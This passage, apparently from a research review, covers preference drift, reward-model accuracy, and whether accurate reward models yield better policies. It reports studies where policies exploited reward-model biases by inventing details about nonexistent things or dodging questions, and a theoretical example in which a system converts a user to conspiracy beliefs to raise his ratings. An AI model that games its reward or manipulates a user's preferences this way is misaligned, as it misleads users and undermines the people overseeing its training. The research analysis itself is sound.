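If the current raters are different people from the original ones, their labels may differ because the two groups always had different tastes. Asking some of the original raters again would show whether they have changed their minds.

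Evaluators could test a model that receives the date, such as one trained with tDPO, by having it rank the same changed pair twice, once with an early date in the prompt and once with a recent one. If the ranking stays the same, the model has not learned how the preference depends on the date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) similarly compares how often a model gives an old answer before and after the document supporting it goes out of date.

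### Testing on each later period

Another approach is to train a model on labels from one period and test it on each later period. If preferences drift, accuracy should fall as the gap grows. *Moral Change or Noise?* did this with people's choices about kidney allocation. The error rate usually rose over time for the participants with the least stable choices.

Falling accuracy could also mean that the later pairs are harder. Suppose a model trained on 2024 labels scores 75% on held-out pairs from 2024 and 55% on pairs from 2026. The developer can train a second model on the same number of 2026 labels. If the second model scores 74% on the 2026 pairs, those pairs are not especially hard or noisy. If it also scores about 55%, the pairs are probably harder or noisier than those from 2024.

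A good score for the second model would not prove that preferences changed, because the 2024 model may have scored poorly due to new topics or a new writing style. The developer can check this by having current raters relabel the 2024 pairs, which keeps the prompts and responses the same. If the 2024 model still scores about 75% with the new labels, its low score on the 2026 pairs probably comes from the new text. If its score drops to 57%, the raters or their preferences have changed.

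Testing on many short periods can also show when the change happened. For example, a sharp drop in accuracy between March and April suggests a change point, which would help the developer choose a window or a discount factor. A slow decline suggests gradual drift, although a gradual change in the prompts could cause the same decline.

### Comparing with a model trained only on recent labels

If a model trained only on recent labels does better than one trained on all of them, the old labels probably make the second model worse. This is fairly strong evidence, because the first model had less data.

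Son and colleagues made this comparison in their synthetic experiment. The model trained on a sliding window of the last 33 steps, after preferences had stopped changing, scored far better than ordinary DPO, so a third of the data was enough to learn the new preferences. They did not include a language model baseline trained only on recent labels. The closest equivalent is NS-DPO on Helpful and Harmless after a change at step 81, where the old labels had almost no weight.

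When the model trained on recent labels does no better, the result is harder to interpret, because that model may have had too little data. Old labels can also lower accuracy on changed pairs while raising it on unchanged ones. With ρ = 0.3, a model trained on all the labels might be right on 90% of unchanged pairs and 25% of changed ones, for an overall score of 70.5%. A model trained on a small set of recent labels might be right on 70% of each and score 70%. The overall scores are nearly equal, even though the first model usually gives the old answer on changed pairs and the second usually gives the new one.

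A fairer comparison would keep the amount of data the same. The developer could have current raters relabel a random sample of the old training pairs, then train one model on the sample with its old labels and another on the sample with its new labels. The prompts and responses would be identical, so any difference between the two models beyond random variation would come from the labels. At a dollar or more per human label, relabeling 5,000 pairs would cost at least $5,000.

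### Adding more possible answers

A pair has only two responses, so a model that is wrong on a changed pair always chooses the old answer. With more responses, evaluators can check whether its errors favour the old answer over other wrong ones. In the dinner example, they could add a bean salad and a mushroom risotto to the roast chicken and the lentil curry. A model that guesses would choose the chicken about a quarter of the time, while a model with the old preference would choose it far more often.

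This works only if the other wrong answers are about as plausible as the old one. If the alternatives to the curry were roast chicken and two recipes with missing ingredients, any competent model that got the question wrong would choose the chicken, whether or not it had learned an outdated preference.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) uses a similar test for outdated facts. It simulates a company whose software licences, prices and contracts keep changing, and records every change. It then checks each wrong answer against the facts at the time the system last updated its data. The answer counts as a "freshness error" if it was right then, and as a "reasoning error" if it was already wrong. When the researchers switched off the scheduled updates for 28 days, freshness errors rose from 4 to 45 out of 180 questions, so the measure responded strongly to a known cause of outdated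 answers.

A system can give a high share of old answers without favouring them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests systems that store statements and search them to answer questions such as which team an athlete plays for now. On 468 test questions, a search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time and a statement about the wrong fact 0.6% of the time. But the store held about two versions of each fact, and both matched the question about equally well, so choosing between them at random would have given a similar result.

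### HorizonBench

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. For each question, a model receives about six months of a user's conversations, averaging 163,000 tokens, and chooses among five replies to the user's latest message. The replies are meant to differ only in which preference they follow.

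In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed since the user first expressed it. If the conversations include the earlier preference, one of the wrong replies follows that preference. Life events cause the changes. The user mentions these events without saying what she now prefers, although she sometimes shows it in later conversations. The researchers used a 13-week survey of 160 people to set how often events change preferences and by how much.

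In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes replies that tell stories. After several life events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she later asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the correct reply gives her three steps, and the reply based on her earlier preference tells a story.

Li and colleagues treat the task as a form of reward-model evaluation in which the correct reply must rank above four others, so chance accuracy is 20%. The 25 models in the main test averaged about 26%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

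Ten models scored below 20%, but this is weak evidence that they followed outdated preferences. The researchers showed each candidate question to five language models without the full conversation history and kept only the 9.4% that all five answered incorrectly. This filter removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favoured questions in which a wrong reply looks more natural than the correct one. On such questions, a model that cannot work out the user's preference and picks the most natural reply will score below chance.

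Eight of the ten models, including GPT-5 (15.4%) and GPT-5 mini (13.3%), also scored below 20% on questions where preferences had not changed. Another set included questions that only three of the five models had to answer incorrectly. Average accuracy on that set was about 12 points higher than on the comparison set, and only four models scored below 20%.

### Did the models choose the old preference?

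On average, 29.2% of the wrong answers followed the user's earlier preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. But about 71% of the wrong answers followed some other preference that the user did not hold, so outdated preferences explain only a small part of the low scores.

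The result also depends heavily on which language model generated the questions:

| Model that generated the questions | Questions | Share of wrong answers that followed the old preference | Gap between changed and unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

Nearly all of the excess over 25% comes from the o3 questions. On the largest set, from Gemini 3 Flash, the models chose the old preference slightly less often than if their errors had been spread evenly. With the looser filter, however, the old preference accounted for 54.3% of errors. The strict filter may have lowered this share by selecting questions in which the models were especially likely to choose other wrong replies.

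All 25 models were also less accurate when preferences had changed, by 2.7 points on average. This gap is small but similar across the three sets of questions. The questions about changed preferences are different from those about unchanged ones and may be harder, which could explain some of the gap. Accuracy was low on both kinds of question, which suggests that the models often failed to identify the user's preference at all.

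### Newer models and a sentence stating the change

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They gave the models either the full history or only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the life event or expressed the new preference. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user states her current preference.

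| Conversations provided | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

The percentages for the old preference are shares of all answers, including correct ones. When given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra followed the old preference in about 52% of its errors and Gemini 4 Argon in 56%, roughly twice what an even spread of errors would give. This is much stronger evidence of outdated answers than the 29.2% in the main test.

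Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. With that sentence, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 33 of the 76 questions on which it had chosen the old preference.

To check whether the content of the sentence mattered, the researchers replaced it with one about clearing out an email inbox. The inbox sentence barely changed GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so some of Gemini 4 Argon's 11-point gain may have had little to do with learning about the change.

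Even with the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra answered about half the questions incorrectly, so failing to infer the change was not its only problem.

Some questions may not have a clear answer. The researchers gave three people the user's earlier preference and her messages about the life event, and asked which of five preferences she would hold afterwards. The majority chose the intended preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. All three chose it on 42 questions, and on those GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2%. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain most of GPT-6 Astra's errors.

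### What carries over to reward accuracy

HorizonBench tests whether a model can infer a new preference from a conversation history, not what happens when developers train a model on old labels. A model could do badly on the benchmark even if all its training labels were recent, and giving old training labels less weight would not necessarily help. The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often a DPO-trained policy keeps outdated preferences.

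The design would be useful for reward models, though. Evaluators could take prompts with several good responses where people's favourite has changed, and measure how often a model ranks the old favourite first. They could then run the same test on a model trained only on recent labels. If the old favourite makes up the same share of both models' errors, it may be scoring highly for reasons unrelated to old labels.

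Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, show why even an old answer can be hard to interpret. They had language models generate 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement out of date, and human experts checked the scenarios. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model whether the user still cycles to work, gave it a request that assumes she does, and gave it an ordinary request for help with her commute. The best of the existing models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded acceptably 55.2% of the time.

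Only the request with the false assumption clearly identifies old answers, because a model fails it by accepting the outdated information. On the other two kinds of question, a model can also fail by claiming not to know or answering vaguely. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that such evasions can hide outdated information. Across four tests, a standard retrieval system gave the old answer to 5–30% of questions when it could decline to answer, and to 15–40% when it had to choose. Reward accuracy avoids this problem because the model has to rank both responses.

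When the new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but correctly handled the request with the false assumption only 30% of the time. In many of the failures, the model could evidently detect that the information was out of date but followed the request anyway.

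## Whether a more accurate reward model gives better behaviour

Reward accuracy measures only how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Users see new responses written by the assistant, so even a high score on current labels is indirect evidence about the assistant's behaviour.

### From ranking responses to producing them

Developers use a separate reward model to improve responses in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling does this without changing the language model, which writes n responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the rewards to update the language model, known as the policy.

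Both methods search for high rewards, and a response can have a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers about sleeping better. The reward model ranks 15 of them in the right order but gives the highest reward to the worst one, which recommends a supplement that does not exist. Best-of-16 sampling would show the user that answer, even though the reward model ranks 105 of the 120 possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%.

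This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analysed the simplest case, in which each reward is the response's true quality plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed, the share of any extra reward that reflects real quality is, on average,

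$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

When the two variances are equal, the share is 50% and the reward model's accuracy is 75%. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a share of about 10%, and an accuracy of 90% to a share of about 90%.

A reward model's errors often follow a pattern, which makes accuracy a worse predictor of results than it would be if the errors were random. For example, if a reward model consistently overrates made-up claims that are stated confidently, training can teach the policy to write more of them. A test set that contains few such responses will not reveal the problem.

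### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Because the true quality of a response can't be observed directly, they used each reward model in turn as the standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They then optimised a policy for a substitute and measured its improvement under the standard, as a share of the improvement achievable by optimising for the standard itself.

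They compared the results with accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models usually gave better results, but models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. They ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the policy could drift towards text on which the rewards were unreliable.

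The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of mediocre and poor responses for best-of-n sampling, and on pairs of very good and mediocre responses for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards responses with high rewards. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the results of best-of-n sampling on mathematics fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation for PPO was only 0.15.

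Randomly flipped labels imitate outdated ones imperfectly, because random flips affect every kind of prompt. Suppose preferences have changed only for cooking questions, which make up 10% of the test pairs, and a reward model still ranks the answers in all those pairs by the old preferences. It can score 90%, and training with it would improve most of the assistant's answers but push nearly all its cooking answers towards what people used to like.

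### Reward variance

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between the policy's responses. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and their rewards all lie between 0.500 and 0.501, the rewards provide little training signal, even if they rank the responses perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues call the spread of these rewards the reward variance. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a different policy would write different responses.

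They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of -1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher reward than everything else, and it can rank all the other responses wrongly.

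To test this, the researchers used the reward model ArmoRM as the standard of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses, some from the policy they wanted to improve and some from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's own rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of the six:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
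|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed rewards improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the Pearson correlation between reward variance and the gain in quality was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and the gain was -0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses and -0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

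The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. They come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train with, and the researchers note that the relationship varies with the models compared. They also measured progress early in training. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM itself, and it could eventually fall. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because picking the top response requires only ranking the responses correctly.

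In a second experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models whose scores on an older benchmark, *RewardBench*, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the largest gain differed between language models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every language model. The rewards it assigned rose the most during training, but the quality of the responses did not rise to match.

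### Errors that do little harm

Reward accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, some of these errors hardly affect reinforcement learning and others speed it up.

An error in the reward model does little harm if the policy almost never produces the affected response. Overrating a response is also usually harmless if its reward is still below the policy's average, because training will generally make that response less probable.

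An error in the reward model can help when it lowers the reward of a mediocre response that the policy writes often. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others -1. When training used these true rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers changed the mediocre response's reward to -1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

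A reward model that still favours an old style of answer will do little damage if the current assistant almost never writes in that style. If the assistant often does, the same error could lead it to keep writing that way after training, even if the reward model gives the best new answers even higher rewards.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust reward accuracy so that it ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Wen and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.61 for PPO, possibly because the ten reward models in Wen's study differed mainly in how many of their labels were flipped, whereas Shang's 13 differed in many ways.

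### Benchmarks checked against results

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence that a more accurate reward model gives better behaviour. The study used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. The reward models ranged from weak to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a few strong models.

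With PPO, the benchmark score was much less informative. The researchers trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. At their best, these policies slightly outperformed a comparable DPO-trained model, which had raised the average test score from 54.1 to 60.3.

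Some reward models with high benchmark scores gave poor results with PPO. This happened most clearly when developers had built the reward model and the policy from different earlier models, but also when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is a prerequisite for good reinforcement learning but does not guarantee it. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

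Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, looked at individual users' preferences. Both responses in each of their pairs are good by general standards, but only one meets the particular user's needs. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its best subject area. The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, and had another language model judge how well the results met each user's needs:

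| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Spearman's correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The two correlations do not support Ma and colleagues' description of accuracy on the benchmark as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy, although two older benchmarks for personal preferences did worse.

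The low correlations are mostly due to InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate model but came second in both tests. Without it, they would be 0.70 and 0.90, so the result depends heavily on one of only six models. The policy was also small, with only half a billion parameters, and its average score before training was 0.136. Two of the reward models made the policy worse.

### Equal accuracy, opposite behaviour

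In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that were both 79.8% accurate. They built one from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model, trained both on preference pairs from the same collection, and used each to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. They used two larger reward models together as the standard of quality.

The researchers asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about made-up laws, novels, towns and other things. An honest answer to the second kind would say that the model cannot verify the item.

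| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
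| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave high rewards to confident, specific claims, so the policies learned to invent them. The Llama one gave high rewards to signs of diligence, so the policies learned to explain how the user could look up the answer instead of giving it. The prompts used for training and for measuring accuracy rarely contained questions of this kind, so the accuracy figures did not reveal either problem.

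Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in reward did not reflect better quality. Quality levelled off but did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that a policy exploits a reward model from its own family more or less than one from another family. This is hard to reconcile with RewardBench 2, which found that lineage was important. The two experiments measured different things, but the training data may also explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models on responses from every family of policy, so no reward model had to score an unfamiliar kind of text.

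*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar case with two generative reward models, which are language models that give their judgments in writing. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, even though its reward kept rising.

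Most of these experiments use a strong reward model or a language model instead of people to judge quality, so their results are only as reliable as that model's judgments. This matters less for the Qwen and Llama policies, because almost anyone would consider inventing a law or refusing to answer a simple question a failure.

### Choosing a reward model

Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, and for choosing one for best-of-n sampling when the test prompts resemble users' prompts. It can also show which preferences a reward model has learned, if the evaluator reports changed and unchanged pairs separately. It is much less reliable for choosing between two fairly good reward models for reinforcement learning. For that purpose, developers can at least measure accuracy on responses from the policy they plan to train, and check that the rewards are not bunched together.

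*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes a more direct check for developers replacing one reward model with another. The developers sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and score them all with both reward models. Then they choose a behaviour, such as using headings, and calculate its covariance with the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. If responses with headings gain more reward from the switch than those without, the new reward model should push the policy towards using more headings.

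The same method could test for outdated preferences. If people used to like long, formatted plans but now want a sentence or two, the developer could check whether the candidate reward model scores the assistant's own long plans above its short responses. The forecast may fail once training has changed the policy a lot, so the method includes repeating the measurement during training.

### DPO-trained policies

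DPO has no separate reward model to optimise against, but how well a model ranks responses can still differ from how well it writes them. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which depends only on the policy's own probabilities, at 40 to 42% in four released models. With perfect training on perfect preference data, those models should have reached a median of 93 to 99%.

DPO rewards a change from the reference model, and that change is often too small to reverse the reference model's ranking of two responses. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 4 higher than for the preferred one. If τ, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, the policy reverses the ranking only when the reward margin reaches 0.4. The loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.51. If the log-probabilities differ by 20, which can easily happen with long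 responses, the loss has to fall to 0.13.

Chen and colleagues tracked this process while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, the model had corrected its ranking of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that its reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

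They also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's own responses to those of another model on 500 prompts. Early in training, the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs also kept improving, so a developer watching only the loss and the ranking accuracy would not have noticed the decline. The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability that the model acquired before preference training.

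Son and colleagues used reward accuracy to score NS-DPO. Their experiments therefore show that a model trained with NS-DPO ranks given pairs of responses more in line with current preferences, but they don't measure how often it writes responses that people now prefer. Their theoretical guarantee applies to the responses a policy generates, but not to the training of a full language model.

The reference model may already have assigned higher probability to the old choices. If NS-DPO reverses that ranking as rarely as ordinary DPO does, the trained model could gain 20 points in reward accuracy and still usually write the older kind of response.

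The experiment on helpfulness and safety would make a good test. Evaluators could give the NS-DPO and DPO policies requests on which the old and new preferences conflict, such as how best to rob a store, and count how often each policy refuses. With real preference data, current raters could compare the two policies' responses without knowing which policy produced them.

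## How people's preferences change, and which ones a model should follow

Son and colleagues built the preference changes into their data, so their experiments cannot show how often people change their minds. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once.

### The same people asked again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

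Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants would not recognise the repeats. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures include repeats within a single session, so part of the inconsistency is probably not due to changes in values.

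The researchers also fitted a simple model to each session's choices to see whether people had changed how they decided. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less the models for those sessions matched, although the correlation was weak (-0.12).

Participants whose choices were less stable were harder to predict. A model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants below the median on both measures of stability than for the 147 above it on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together. Part of the gap would exist even if preferences didn't drift, because people who contradict themselves are hard to predict at any time.

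The trend over time is better evidence of drift. The researchers trained a model on one of a person's sessions and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance in the fourth. The rise was smaller for other participants.

Li and colleagues ran a longer survey to make the simulated users in HorizonBench realistic. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as food and work style, on a seven-point scale. About every two weeks, they also named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5%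 of 470 experiences (95% interval 13.2 to 21.9%).

A move of three points, such as from 6 to 3, could easily reverse a person's choice between two responses. But participants picked preferences that they expected the event to affect, so the figure is probably too high for preferences in general. It also does not show that the events caused the changes, because some ratings would have moved anyway. A comparison with planned events that never took place would help separate the events' effects from changes that would have happened without them.

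*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a much smaller test on chatbot responses. Ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the switches were random, even a model that knew each person's usual choice would match only about 68 to 80% of such labels. The paper then tested its models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better", because those choices were more consistent.

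### Dated votes on chatbots

Preference datasets can cover years, and the largest dated records come from public websites that compare chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the website ran the models.

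For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, compared with an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. The rise appeared among people who kept voting, whom the researchers tracked by network address. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers think people's standards rose as better models appeared.

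Choices between the two answers were much steadier. People cast 92% of these votes in 2024. That year, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. Reward accuracy depends only on which response people prefer, so higher standards alone would not lower it. Higher standards matter more to a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for single answers, because an answer that users accepted in 2023 might get a thumbs-down a year later.

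The overall share could stay steady even if people's preferences changed. Suppose voters came to prefer shorter answers. Concise models would win more often and wordy ones less often, but if the stronger model was the concise one in half the pairs, the two effects could cancel out. The Arena log contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can use it to check whether this happened or to compute reward accuracy.

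Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government opened in October 2024, does publish the text. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from the site's July 2026 release, which records when people voted. Answers with more bold text tended to win, even after allowing for length, other formatting and vocabulary. Their statistical model picked the winner in 64% of votes, but they had fitted it to those same votes, so the figure does not show how well a model trained on early votes would predict later ones.

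Researchers could use this release to test for drift by training a reward model on the first year of votes and measuring its reward accuracy in each later month. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, one legal obstacle is that the terms allow people to analyse responses from proprietary models and some open ones, but not to train on them. The release also has no user identifiers, so a falling score might mean that different people were voting.

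Chatbot Arena could supply fresh test sets too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 16,038 of its votes on 20 leading models, and notes that the site's operators could repeat the collection to capture new models and changed preferences. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a reward model on one year's chatbot votes and measures its reward accuracy on votes from later years.

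### Why a later choice may differ

Even if accuracy fell on later votes, those votes would not necessarily be the better standard. Whether they are depends on why people changed their choices.

People's preferences sometimes change because they have learned something. A man who picked an answer recommending a sleep supplement may reject that answer after reading that the supplement does not work. His old label was a mistake by his own standards, and a model should stop following it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses alignment with "informed" preferences of this kind, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer.

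Tiredness can make a later choice worse. In the kidney study, the 196 people who answered the repeated scenarios most consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been saving effort, which would make their careful early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later choices. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

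Other changes have no direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1964 study by Converse, who found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. They seemed to have no settled opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same, especially on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. When they removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers therefore do not always cancel out, even in a large group.

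If a person's choices vary at random, the newest label should get no extra weight. Suppose someone picks the formatted sleep plan 70% of the time. Her latest choice has a 70% chance of matching her usual preference, while the majority of nine choices has a 90% chance. A method that concentrates on the latest labels loses some of that added accuracy. Keswani and colleagues suggest methods such as NS-DPO when people have changed their minds, and noise-tolerant methods when their choices vary at random.

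Telling a change of mind from indecision takes more than two answers. If a woman picks chicken in January and vegetable curry in June, she may have become a vegetarian or she may like both. Over four answers, chicken, chicken, curry, curry suggests a change of mind, while chicken, curry, chicken, curry suggests indecision. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency over time as one sign of a genuine preference, along with consistency across different wordings and a link to what the person actually does. A consistency test used carelessly would discard the new vegetarian's answers along with those of people who answered at random.

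People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. A user whose assistant always gives vague medical answers may stop wanting precise ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such preferences can form under oppressive or addictive conditions, without the person becoming better informed. An assistant could create those conditions itself.

### Eight possible targets

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI system can change what a person wants. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. In the extended model, the reward for an action also depends on the person's state of mind θ (theta), which the agent's actions can alter.

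In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at -100. It turns him into a believer, however, and he then rates each further dose at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, H is the number of steps, and θₜ is Bob's state of mind at step t. The system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. With three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

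Judging every step by Bob's original preferences, θ₀, avoids this. But if Bob had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, a system following this rule would keep him a believer, even if he later tried to give up those beliefs.

Following someone's original preferences can also lead them into a life they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that follows his ambition gets him to become a poet, then keeps encouraging him when he is miserable.

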